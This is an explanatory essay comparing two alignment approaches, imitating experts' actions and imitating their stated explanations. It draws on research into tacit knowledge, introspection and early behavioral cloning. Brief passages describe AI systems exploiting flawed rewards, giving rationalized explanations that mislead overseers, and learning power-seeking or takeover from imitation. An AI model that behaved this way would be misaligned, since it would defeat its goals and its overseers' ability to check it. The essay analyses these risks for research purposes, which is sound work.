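# Imitating expert actions versus imitating expert explanations as alignment strategies

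## What is the difference between imitating what experts do and imitating what they say?

Imitation learning methods train a machine learning system on examples of people performing a task so that it learns to perform the task similarly. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, researchers have proposed imitation as an alternative to giving a system an objective and letting it search for the best way to reach it. A designer who chooses imitation must still decide whether the system should imitate experts' recorded actions or the explanations experts give when asked about them. Those explanations do not always match the experts' actual reasons.

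A person can make good decisions but explain them badly. In *A System Of Logic, Ratiocinative And Inductive*, John Stuart Mill tells of a sensible man who became governor of a colony and had to preside over its court without legal training. The eighteenth-century English judge Lord Mansfield advised him to give his decisions boldly, since they would probably be right, but never to give reasons, since they would almost certainly be wrong. Mill explains that past experience guided such a man directly, not through general rules, so any reason he gave would be an afterthought. On this view, a machine that copied the governor's rulings would do better than one that copied his arguments. But Mill also thought Mansfield would have much preferred an equally experienced judge who had drawn sound general principles from that experience and could justify his judgments. Mill called the lack of such principles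 a defect and "often a source of errors".

### Why copy experts at all?

The usual alternative is to write a reward function, a formula that scores the system's performance, and train the system to raise its score. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, notes that good rewards are hard to design, that a system can exploit the flaws in a bad one, and that learning by trial and error can be costly or unsafe. For example, a hospital that rewarded a system for low mortality on a ward might get one that moves all very sick patients to other wards.

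Designers can also use inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward from an expert's behavior and then optimizes it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes this as a shift from asking how the expert acts to asking why. The "why" is a mathematical function that an algorithm fits to the behavior, so the expert doesn't have to explain anything. But *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) restates the known result that even someone who knew exactly what the expert would do in every situation could not determine which reward function was behind it. For example, a nurse's decisions might fit "keep patients alive" and "avoid blame for a death" equally well in every recorded case. A system that optimized the wrong one would act differently from her when the two aims conflicted.

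Imitation avoids that choice because the system copies acceptable conduct, so nobody has to write down or infer a full set of values. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the argument that an agent that imitates aligned human behavior well enough should be aligned too. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and does it. He wrote in Arbital's *Against mimicry* that its main safety advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". In a variant he described in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the person alone works out how to do the task, and the AI system tries only to make its output indistinguishable from the person's.

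Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human.

Christiano nevertheless judged the copycat seriously flawed, because the argument depends on how exact the copy is. Suppose a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, but knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The trainer wants it to succeed slowly, which the person never demonstrates. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also notes that even a perfect imitator is only as good as its source, apart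 from gains in speed and consistency.

### Learning from the action alone

An invented example illustrates the choice of data. A senior nurse on a surgical ward decides which patients should go to intensive care. Three of her cases follow.

| Patient | Breaths per minute | Temperature | Ward note | Her action | Her reason, given afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 38.1 °C | Talkative this morning, now answers in single words | Intensive care | "Fast breathing and a fever" |
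| B | 24 | 38.1 °C | Chatting with visitors | Stays on the ward | "Comfortable, check again in an hour" |
| C | 17 | 37.0 °C | Talkative this morning, now answers in single words | Intensive care | "I wanted a closer watch on him" |

What decided the matter for A and C was that a talkative patient had gone quiet. She mentions this in neither case.

Action cloning, which most of the literature calls behavioral cloning, trains a model to predict the action an expert took in each recorded situation. Its data are pairs $(s, a)$, where the situation $s$ is the chart and the note, and the action $a$ is the expert's decision. Companies can collect such pairs without interrupting anyone, for example by using screen snapshots as situations and clicks as actions. In April 2026 Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screen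 snapshots as training data for AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026).

Training then minimizes the negative log-probability of the expert's action, which Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, write as

$$L_{\text{action}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

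Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model gives to the expert's action in situation $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the recorded cases. With natural logarithms, a model that gave patient A's transfer a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of about 0.11 on that case. The loss would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1.

Patients A and B have the same breathing rate and temperature, but the nurse transferred only one of them. A model that used only those two numbers would have to give both patients the same chance of transfer. Its best prediction would be 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that also used the ward note could tell the patients apart and bring the loss close to zero. Training therefore pushes the resulting model, called the action clone, to use a cue in the note that the nurse never named. The method's main attraction is that it can absorb tacit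 judgment, the part of an expert's judgment that affects decisions but that the expert cannot put into words.

An example from Mill shows the appeal of imitating what experts do. A Scottish manufacturer hired an English dyer, famous for his colors, to teach the other workmen. The dyer measured his ingredients by the handful and could not convert the handfuls into weights, so he could not teach anyone his skill. Someone could have recorded the amounts he used by weighing each handful.

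If the hospital's records left out the ward notes, patients A and B would look identical, and no amount of training could teach the clone the difference. Even with the notes, a low loss doesn't show which rule the clone has learned. Patient B had visitors, and the notes for A and C mention none, so "patients without visitors go to intensive care" fits these three records as well as "patients who have gone quiet go to intensive care". More cases would probably distinguish the two rules, but somebody would have to notice that both fit.

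### Adding the explanation

Explanation imitation trains a model to produce the reasons experts state, usually together with the action those reasons support. Each record becomes a triple $(s, x, a)$, with the explanation $x$ between the situation and the action. The model now has to predict both $x$ and $a$, and the probability of the two together splits into two factors:

$$p(x, a \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, x)$$

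Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the explanation enters the loss as one extra term:

$$L_{\text{both}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,x,a)}\big[-\alpha \log p(x \mid s) - \log p(a \mid s, x)\big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much errors in the explanation count relative to errors in the action. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the form Yang and colleagues use, where $x$ is the intermediate steps of an expert's computation, such as the branches a search algorithm tried. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023), which trains agents on paired thoughts and actions, sets $\alpha$ to 2. Removing the explanation term and no longer conditioning the action on $x$ gives plain action cloning.

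The case for collecting explanations is that different thinking can lead to the same action. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, much demanding work may rest on intuition and planning that human actions reflect poorly. Psychology offers some support. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for models of how individual people make risky choices, with and without transcripts of those people thinking aloud. The transcripts improved predictions on held-out data and, for 69.4% of participants, led to a structurally different model. At least for risky choices, then, the transcripts added information that the search had not obtained from the choices alone.

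The nurse's explanations would convey less than her decisions. For patient A, a model that imitates her explanations learns to write "Fast breathing and a fever" and then to choose intensive care. Patient B has the same breathing rate and fever, but the nurse writes a different sentence about B, so the model has to use the ward note to predict which sentence she would write. It may well learn to write "Fast breathing and a fever" when a feverish patient has gone quiet. Its decisions would then match hers on all three patients, but its explanations would leave out what hers left out. Such an explanation is a rationalization, a plausible reason that did not cause the decision. A junior doctor who applied the sentence as a rule would send patient B to intensive care as well.

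A designer can try to prevent this by letting the action depend on the explanation alone, so that the second factor becomes $p(a \mid x)$. Yang and colleagues describe a version of this approach for cases where the last recorded step contains everything needed to choose the action. The approach does not fix the nurse's explanation, because the patient's silence would still determine which sentence the model wrote, and that sentence would then determine the action.

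### Three things people call an explanation

So far $x$ has been the reason the nurse gave afterwards, but an expert's words can take other forms, and the form affects what a model can learn from them. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) sorted verbal reports partly by when the person speaks and partly by how general the question is.

A think-aloud report is what a person says about their thoughts while doing a task. In Ericsson and Simon's account, the person voices whatever they are attending to at that moment. At A's bedside the nurse might have murmured, "Breathing's up, he's hot, he was chatting this morning." A recording could include a mention of his silence if she attended to it, but if she reacted to it without attending to it, the recording would leave it out too.

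When people explain their actions afterwards, they rely on memory and infer what they can't remember. In *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, some clinicians interviewed after seeing patients used phrases such as "it is probably because I thought", which sounds more like working out a reason than recalling one. Researchers try to limit this problem by asking quickly. *Registered nurses' clinical reasoning in home-based care* held its conversations immediately after each care visit, partly to reduce rationalization after the fact.

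An expert might give a general principle in answer to a broader question, such as "How do you decide whom to transfer?" The nurse might reply that she transfers surgical patients who are breathing fast and have a fever. She may be describing a procedure she follows, or she may be piecing one together from the cases she remembers. Ericsson and Simon warn that people are prone to do the latter when asked a general question.

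### Three places to put it in training

When the model produces the explanation before the action, as in the loss above, the explanation can influence the action. Language models do this when they write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. An overseer can read the explanation before anything happens to the patient.

The order can also run the other way. The model chooses the action from the situation and then writes a reason for it:

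$$p(x, a \mid s) = p(a \mid s)\; p(x \mid s, a)$$

By the rules of probability, the left-hand side is the same quantity as before, but the resulting system behaves differently in use. It chooses the action before it writes the first word of the explanation, so nothing in the explanation can change the action. For patient A, the system clones the expert's action and then adds an explanation. Training on explanations may still influence the decision indirectly, since one network usually produces both. Yang and colleagues discuss a related arrangement in which the model predicts the action and the explanation separately from the same situation, with the explanation as a side task. In their experiments, putting the steps before the action worked better when the recorded steps really did compute the action.

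A model can also learn explanations without seeing any action. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe work at the AI company Anthropic that included training models on documents about the principles its assistant Claude should follow. They compared several kinds of training data, including conversations that showed only acceptable conduct and conversations in which the assistant also explained its reasons. They use "reasoning" to mean the explanation a user sees, not a hidden chain of thought.

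A model that learned and followed only the nurse's general principle would agree with her about patient A. But it would send patient B to intensive care and leave patient C on the ward, whereas she kept B on the ward and sent C to intensive care. However, a doctor could read the principle, see that it ignored a sudden change in how a patient talks, and add a line about it, which nobody can do with the action clone.

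### What a comparison has to measure

Agreement with the nurse on familiar patients is the easiest thing to measure, but the least informative about how a system will behave after training. Eventually the system will meet an out-of-distribution situation, one unlike those in its training data. Suppose the next patient speaks little English and has answered in single words since he arrived. A clone that had learned to react to short answers might transfer him for no reason. A system following a principle about fever would not be misled by his speech, though it would miss a patient like C. One standard of comparison is therefore how well each kind of imitator copes with new situations.

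Another is oversight, meaning how well people can check and correct the system. Suppose a doctor on night duty asks why a patient is going to intensive care. From the action clone she gets only a probability. From the explanation imitator she gets a sentence, which helps her if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the action. If it is a rationalization that cites a fever, she may check the patient's temperature, find the fever, and approve a transfer whose real basis she never examined.

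The remaining standard is safety, which concerns harm that the training itself might build in. Cohen and Hutter treat human-like conduct as a safe target for training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) objects that people have their own goals and are not always benign, so a system that imitates them may learn malice and power-seeking along with skill, and may be able to act faster and on a larger scale than anyone it learned from. Imitation could also pass on smaller faults. If the nurse on the ward sometimes delays a transfer to avoid an argument with the intensive care unit, a system that imitates her actions may learn to do the same, while her stated reasons probably leave that habit out.

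## How much of their judgment can experts put into words?

The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that everyone is, to some degree, like the hypothetical nurse who moved patient A without mentioning his silence. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His example was that most people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others but usually can't say how they do it.

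Polanyi described a partial remedy that the police had begun to use, which was to show witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features. By choosing the closest pictures, a witness could convey much of a face that they could not have described. How much people can tell us therefore depends partly on how we ask. But Polanyi pointed out that witnesses still could not say how they matched the pictures to their memory.

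Psychologists usually attribute experts' difficulty in describing what they do to practice. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, describe beginners as starting with facts about a task that they can state. Over years of practice, these facts become knowledge of how to do the task, which works faster and without conscious attention, and the expert loses access to the separate steps. For instance, an experienced driver can change gear while talking but might have to mime the movement to list the steps, which a learner can recite.

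Ericsson and Simon cite a 1966 experiment in which people memorized lists of paired items. The earlier lists contained words that could link the pairs in the last one, and most people said afterwards that they had used at least one such link. A group that practiced the last list for ten more rounds reported using links less often, presumably because the extra practice had made the second item of each pair come to mind directly.

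### What surgeons leave out

Researchers can measure the gap in surgery by listing the steps of an operation and counting how many a surgeon mentions. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports such a count for cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure in which a surgeon cuts into the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers videotaped three expert surgeons teaching the procedure. They then questioned the surgeons using cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for drawing out what experts know about a task, often through structured interviews. They did the same analysis with three more surgeons and drew up a reference list of 46 steps.

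| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average share omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The surgeons explained how to carry out an action, as opposed to just naming it, for only 13% of the actions.

The averages in the table imply that the surgeons covered about 40% of the steps while teaching. They covered only 44% when they described the procedure from memory at the start of their interviews, which suggests that they hadn't left out many steps on purpose to spare beginners. The interviewer's prompts raised the figure to 66%.

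Sullivan and colleagues had found much the same with colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They told three surgeons known as outstanding teachers to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. The most thorough explained how to do 50% of the essential steps and mentioned 43% of the decision points. The other two explained 30% and 26% of the steps and mentioned 25% and 38% of the decision points, respectively.

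Each study had only three surgeons in its teaching sessions, and both took place at the University of Southern California, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The researchers built the colonoscopy checklist from what surgeons said in interviews, and the cricothyrotomy list seems to have been made the same way. Any part of the skill that no surgeon could describe was therefore missing from the list and couldn't be scored as an omission. The studies show how much surgeons fail to volunteer, but not how much they are unable to say. Even after prompting, the cricothyrotomy surgeons left out a third of the steps, but those steps aren't necessarily tacit, because some surgeons may do the operation differently.

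The missing steps seem to matter to learners. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to learn cricothyrotomy from ordinary materials or from materials based on interviews with six experts. Both groups had a lecture with step-by-step instructions, a demonstration and guided practice. On a model of a neck, the group with the interview-based materials scored an average of 17.75 out of 19, against 15.14 for the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly on a written test. Some of the advantage on the neck model may come from teaching to the test, because the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the new materials and one of the interviewed surgeons taught the group that used them.

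### What a good interview recovers

Surgical checklists consist mostly of procedure. Research on neonatal intensive care nurses comes closer to the ward nurse's judgment about patient A. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied how these nurses recognize early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in newborns. The psychologist Gary Klein, whose company did the research, recalled in *Sources of Power* (1998) that the nurses at first attributed their judgments to intuition or experience.

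The interviewers learned more by asking about particular babies. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) reports that 36% of the cues the nurses had used to diagnose early sepsis correctly appeared in neither the medical literature nor training materials. These cues included poor muscle tone, swelling and what the nurses called "sick eyes". Educators later added the new cues to textbooks.

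Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same interview technique to study necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that kills part of a baby's bowel. She interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals for up to two hours each. She first asked each nurse for an incident in which they had suspected the disease and been right. They drew a timeline of it together, and Militello went through it asking what the nurse had thought and suspected at each point. Then she asked for a case in which the nurse's hunch had been wrong and one in which they had missed the early signs.

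Textbooks of the time often listed the signs of the disease without saying which came early and which came late. The nurses knew the order, and they judged each sign against the history of the particular baby. Militello was able to turn their stories into rules:

- One or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly, make an experienced nurse watch for more.
- Two or more such signs together with signs of infection usually make her call a doctor or the nurse in charge.
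- Any late sign, such as a hard abdomen, makes her call a doctor at once.

The nurses described cases, and the researcher generalized these rules from them, so no nurse had to come up with a rule in answer to a general question. A designer collecting explanations to train a model on could do the same, and would probably get better data than by asking each expert how they decide.

The interviews have weaknesses as evidence, though. Militello expected highly experienced nurses to use different strategies from less experienced ones, but found few differences. She suggested that the less experienced group, all of whom had nursed for at least two years, may have already learned the strategies. The nurses also knew the outcomes of the cases they described, and a nurse who knows that a baby fell ill may remember warning signs she hardly noticed at the time. Militello does not report checking the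 nurses' memories against the babies' charts.

Good interviews also take a long time. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis of colonoscopy took about 30 hours. Recording decisions takes far less time, so a designer may prefer action cloning even where experts could explain themselves to a patient interviewer.

### What stays unsaid after the interview

Militello's list of infection signs includes "look of the baby". An experienced nurse knows what that means, but a new nurse learns only that there is a look to watch for, and somebody will have to show her a baby who has it. "Sick eyes" has the same limitation. So does the colonoscopy checklist item about determining how hard to push without causing harm. It identifies a decision the surgeon has to make but doesn't explain how to make it, which the surgeon does by feel.

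Such cases differ from ordinary omissions. A surgeon who leaves a step out of an explanation because nobody asked about it could state it at once. The neonatal nurses named some of their cues only after a long interview about a particular baby. But no interview is likely to help them describe the look of a sick baby well enough for a stranger to recognize it. Wilson and Dunn's *Self-Knowledge* counts perception and motor learning among the mental processes that people cannot observe in themselves, and both the look and the push depend on these.

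Even then, someone else may be able to put into words what the expert can't. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi explained that a cyclist stays upright by steering into a series of curves, each with a sharpness proportional to the bicycle's angle of lean divided by the square of its speed. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and knowing it would not help anyone learn to ride, but an observer worked it out from what cyclists do. Similarly, an engineer could measure the force on the colonoscope with a sensor, and a statistician can fit a model to a judge's decisions to estimate how much weight the judge gives each piece of information.

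Action cloning has its best chance with skills like these. A clone trained on photographs of babies might learn to recognize the look, but one trained on charts probably could not.

### When the stated reason is wrong

A careful reader might notice when an explanation leaves out a reason, but a wrong reason hides the omission. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people often give wrong reasons for what they do without realizing it. In one of their studies, 52 passersby in a store judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

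Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he wandered past and set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier first gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

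According to Nisbett and Wilson, people who explain their behavior often rely on a common-sense theory about what would plausibly cause it, rather than on introspection. In one test, students read a disturbing passage from a novel, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without it predicted almost the same effect, so the first group's reports about themselves contained nothing that an outsider could not have guessed.

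On this account, people report accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. "Fast breathing and a fever" is a plausible reason for anyone to send a patient to intensive care, so the nurse could give it whether or not it had influenced her decision.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, tested whether wrong explanations sound different from right ones. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Many participants did not notice, and explained a choice they had never made. These explanations were about as specific, emotional and confident as the explanations of real choices. This is a problem for explanation imitation, because a designer can't clean the training data by throwing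 out the reasons that sound unconvincing.

### Ericsson and Simon's reply

Ericsson and Simon did not dispute these results, but they blamed many of them on the questions. Interviewers often asked too late, after the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory. Sometimes they asked for information people never had. For example, people in one experimental group can't remember why they behaved differently from another group, because they never made the comparison. Other questions were easy to answer with a plausible theory, so people had little reason to search their memories.

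People's reports are much more accurate when researchers ask them to speak during the task. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another experiment, the reasons people gave fitted their choices on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But both tasks required people to work out rules and apply them, which is the kind of thinking that is easiest to put into words.

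Ericsson and Simon also accept that a report can be accurate and still leave a lot out, especially steps that practice has made automatic. For example, the colonoscopy surgeons thought aloud as they worked and still left out more than half of the decision points. They were also talking to a student, which isn't quite the same as thinking aloud to oneself, but the student's presence should have given them a reason to say more. A designer who trains a model on think-aloud reports can therefore expect fewer invented reasons than in later accounts, but should not expect the reports to be complete.

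### Do people know their own priorities?

Other researchers think that Nisbett and Wilson's examples prove less than they seem to. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that psychologists have overestimated unconscious effects in general. The stocking study shows how this might happen. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers may look from left to right and wait to choose until they have seen every pair. A shopper who says "this pair seemed best" may be reporting her last thought correctly without knowing that she would have thought the same about any pair she saw last. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that skeptical readings of the study are based on a misunderstanding of what introspection is supposed to reveal.

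*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence for self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of movies, each described by nine attributes such as size or the quality of the plot. They then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy, reported that participant's weights less accurately than the participant did. This suggests that participants weren't just guessing from common sense or from their own past choices.

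Morris and colleagues also found that only 40% of their participants weighed all the attributes and added them up, as earlier research had assumed everyone does. The rest took shortcuts, such as considering a single attribute. Earlier researchers who compared people's reports with the wrong model of their choices could easily have underestimated how much those people knew.

The nurse had a harder task than the participants judging homes, because Morris and colleagues showed those participants nine labeled attributes and asked only how much each one mattered. The nurse had to recognize that a patient's silence was an attribute at all. So people may accurately report how they weigh the listed attributes of a home, while a nurse explains a judgment as "Fast breathing and a fever" and leaves out the silence.

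The evidence from professional judgments is less encouraging. The second study in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) recorded which information 30 British family doctors looked at while deciding on prescriptions. The doctors' ratings of how much each item influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not the pattern of what had actually affected their decisions. Perhaps the doctors knew what they had paid attention to and assumed that it had determined their decisions. This is what we would expect from Ericsson and Simon's theory, which says that people can report what they attended to. If the same is true of other experts, a designer can learn from their stated reasons what they looked at, which is useful but falls short of a faithful explanation.

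People may also recognize their priorities better than they can state them. In studies published in 1989 and 1992, the psychologists Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty had students judge a long series of cases and calculated how much weight each student gave each factor. Later they showed each student several sets of weights, including the student's own and those of other people. Many students picked out their own set, although research of this kind had often found that people state their weights poorly. Similarly, the 32 participants in the first study of family doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the policies researchers had calculated from their decisions.

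This resembles Polanyi's witness, who can choose the right nose from a collection but can't describe it. A designer could add this kind of choice to explanation imitation with little effort. The nurse would see several candidate explanations, one of which mentions the patient's silence, and choose the one that fits her decision instead of writing her reasons from scratch. But she might pick the most respectable one, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict.

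### Can explaining a judgment make it worse?

Experts' explanations may be incomplete or wrong, and asking for them may also interfere with the judgment itself. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery and later asked them to identify the robber in a lineup. People who had first written a description of his face did worse than people who had done an unrelated task. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing.

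Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for a joint report published in 2014 and found that the effect was real but that its size depended heavily on timing. In the original, describing the face had lowered correct identifications by about 25 percentage points. In the replications, it lowered them by 4 points when people wrote the description right after the video, and by 16 points when they wrote it 20 minutes later, shortly before the lineup.

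Whether describing an experience makes it harder to recognize later may also depend on expertise. Melcher and Schooler (1996) had people taste a wine, either describe it or do something else, and then try to recognize it among others. Describing the wine hurt recognition for untrained regular drinkers but not for trained experts, who presumably had words that matched what they could taste. Similarly, putting a patient's breathing rate into words may not impair an experienced nurse's judgment, but trying to describe the look of the patient's face may.

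Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for this. They held that speaking aloud changes a person's thinking only when it makes them attend to something they would otherwise have ignored, and describing a face feature by feature probably does that. A designer who collects explanations could reduce the risk by recording the nurse's decision before asking for her reason, though her report would then be less immediate. Language models, too, do worse on some tasks when they reason in words first.

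### Is moral judgment any different?

Alignment researchers also care about moral judgment. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, thinks people mostly come up with arguments for their moral judgments after making them. If so, these judgments may be no easier to explain than clinical ones, even though people argue about them all the time. In a 2000 study that he never formally published, he and two colleagues told students about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception and no ill effects. Most students said this was wrong and gave reasons such as the risk of birth defects. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these reasons out, many dropped them but said they still just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as a sign that people judge by intuition and then use reasoning to defend the judgment.

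Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) objected that the students might have had good reasons that the interviewer wouldn't accept. When they repeated the study, many participants did not believe that the siblings would really escape harm. Once the researchers accounted for these doubts, almost nobody was dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) answered that people who appeal to harm in this case often don't apply the same principle to other cases, although one would expect them to if harm were their real reason. The dispute remains open. Whichever side is right, a story made up to defeat every argument is a poor guide to everyday moral judgment.

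In *Justice judgments*, 49 employees rated the fairness of 56 performance appraisals from their own organization, and researchers inferred from the ratings what each employee took into account. The employees differed greatly from one another, but each was fairly consistent across similar cases. Their descriptions of how they judged fairness showed limited insight. These results suggest a gap between how people make moral judgments and how they describe making them, much like the gap found in medical judgment.

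Some philosophers think experts can never put all of their judgment into words. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argued that nobody can write down what a virtuous person knows as a set of rules. However carefully someone drafted the rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong, even to the person who wrote them. A kind person sees what matters in a situation, but she has no formula that settles in advance when one consideration outweighs another. She can still explain a particular choice by saying, "He was embarrassed, so I changed the subject," but she can't give a rule for when embarrassment should decide the matter. If McDowell is right, a model could learn from her explanations of individual cases, but a list of her principles would always leave out some of what she knows.

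Julia Annas, who compares virtue to practical skill, expects more of experts. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), she distinguishes a skill from a knack. A learner who wants a skill has to understand what the teacher is doing and why, and someone who has the skill can explain it. An apprentice electrician who only copied his teacher's movements would not know what to do in a house with different wiring. By this standard, Mill's governor, who made sound rulings but gave bad reasons for them, had only a knack. An action clone that had just memorized the nurse's cases would also have only a knack.

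The surgeons pose a problem for Annas if she means that experts can give a full account on request. Although they were respected teachers, their explanations left out about half of what they did. But they could explain much more with a good interviewer, and Annas could reasonably accept an account that takes hours of questioning to draw out. Her requirement is hardest to meet for something like how a sick baby looks, which an expert can teach only by pointing to a sick baby.

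## On familiar cases, which imitator judges better?

In the 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from a human specialist, usually by interview. They often met specialists who could not explain what they did. Interviews worked badly for skills such as flying a fast plane, where the pilot has to react before there is time to think. Some researchers instead asked operators to demonstrate a task rather than explain it, as Sammut (1996) describes in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*. The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed this method and named it behavioral cloning, according to Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*. He and two colleagues published the first demonstration of the method in 1990, on the task of balancing a pole.

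An imitator can do well on familiar cases by matching the expert's decisions or by making correct ones. These differ whenever the expert is wrong, and researchers have seldom measured both in the same study.

### Learning to fly

The best-known early clones were autopilots. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) changed a flight simulator so that whenever a pilot moved a control, it logged the new setting and the plane's speed, height, position and angles. Three people each flew the same route 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, flew straight, turned right, turned left back toward the runway, lined up with it and landed. The logs contained about 90,000 events.

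A learning program then turned each pilot's log into decision trees, branching series of questions about the situation that end in an action. The researchers divided the flight into seven stages and built four trees for each stage, one for each control. They cloned each pilot separately because people fly differently. For example, one pilot might hold a steady height with the throttle and another by tilting the nose. To allow for reaction time, they paired each action with the state of the plane a moment earlier.

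Some of the trees were very simple. One pilot's take-off tree for the elevators, which tilt the nose up or down, amounted to pulling back hard on the stick if the plane was moving and its nose was no more than 4 degrees above the horizon, and otherwise keeping the elevators level. Because of the built-in delay, the nose usually rose to about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot achieved.

The clone flew very smoothly. A person's log contains lapses of attention and subsequent corrections, which follow no consistent pattern. The learning program cut back branches that seemed to reflect only such accidents and kept what the pilot did regularly. Michie's group had seen the same thing in pole balancing and called it the clean-up effect. Michie and Camacho (1994) report in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* that their clone controlled a simulated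 F-16 more tightly than the person it had learned from.

Clones also did well in industrial simulations. Sammut describes one that learned from a human scheduler's decisions over 200 shifts how to assign workers to stations in a telephone factory. On 25 simulated shifts, it did at least as well as the scheduler and clearly better than a conventional optimizing program. In another study, 12 volunteers learned to move a load with a simulated crane, and a clone outperformed its trainer. Half of the volunteers saw only dials and did not know they were operating a crane, yet they did as well as the others. They were not using an understanding of cranes, so an explanation in terms of ropes and swinging loads would not have described how they did the task.

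The clean-up effect does not always occur. Bratko (1997), summing up studies of planes, cranes and other machines, writes that clones had "occasionally" surpassed their originals in each area. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, later admitted that the first clones were "brittle and difficult to understand", with brittle meaning that a clone could fail if a flight began differently or something disturbed it. This brittleness matters more in new situations than in familiar ones.

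The closest attempt to building an autopilot from what pilots say was a method that David Stirling developed in 1995. An expert rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each control affects each goal, such as a steady height, and a program worked out control rules from the ratings. Bain and Sammut report that these rules flew the same simulator more smoothly and more robustly than the clones. But for the left turn, Stirling's method also needed target values for roll, pitch, airspeed and climb rate, with a tolerance for each, while cloning needed only a definition of where the turn began and ended. The expert's stated knowledge therefore explains only part of the improvement.

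### A formula for each clinician

Psychologists had been cloning judges for decades before Michie named the method. They called it policy capturing, which means inferring the weights a judge gives to each piece of information by fitting a statistical model to the judge's decisions. The model is usually a weighted sum:

$$\hat{Y}_s = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

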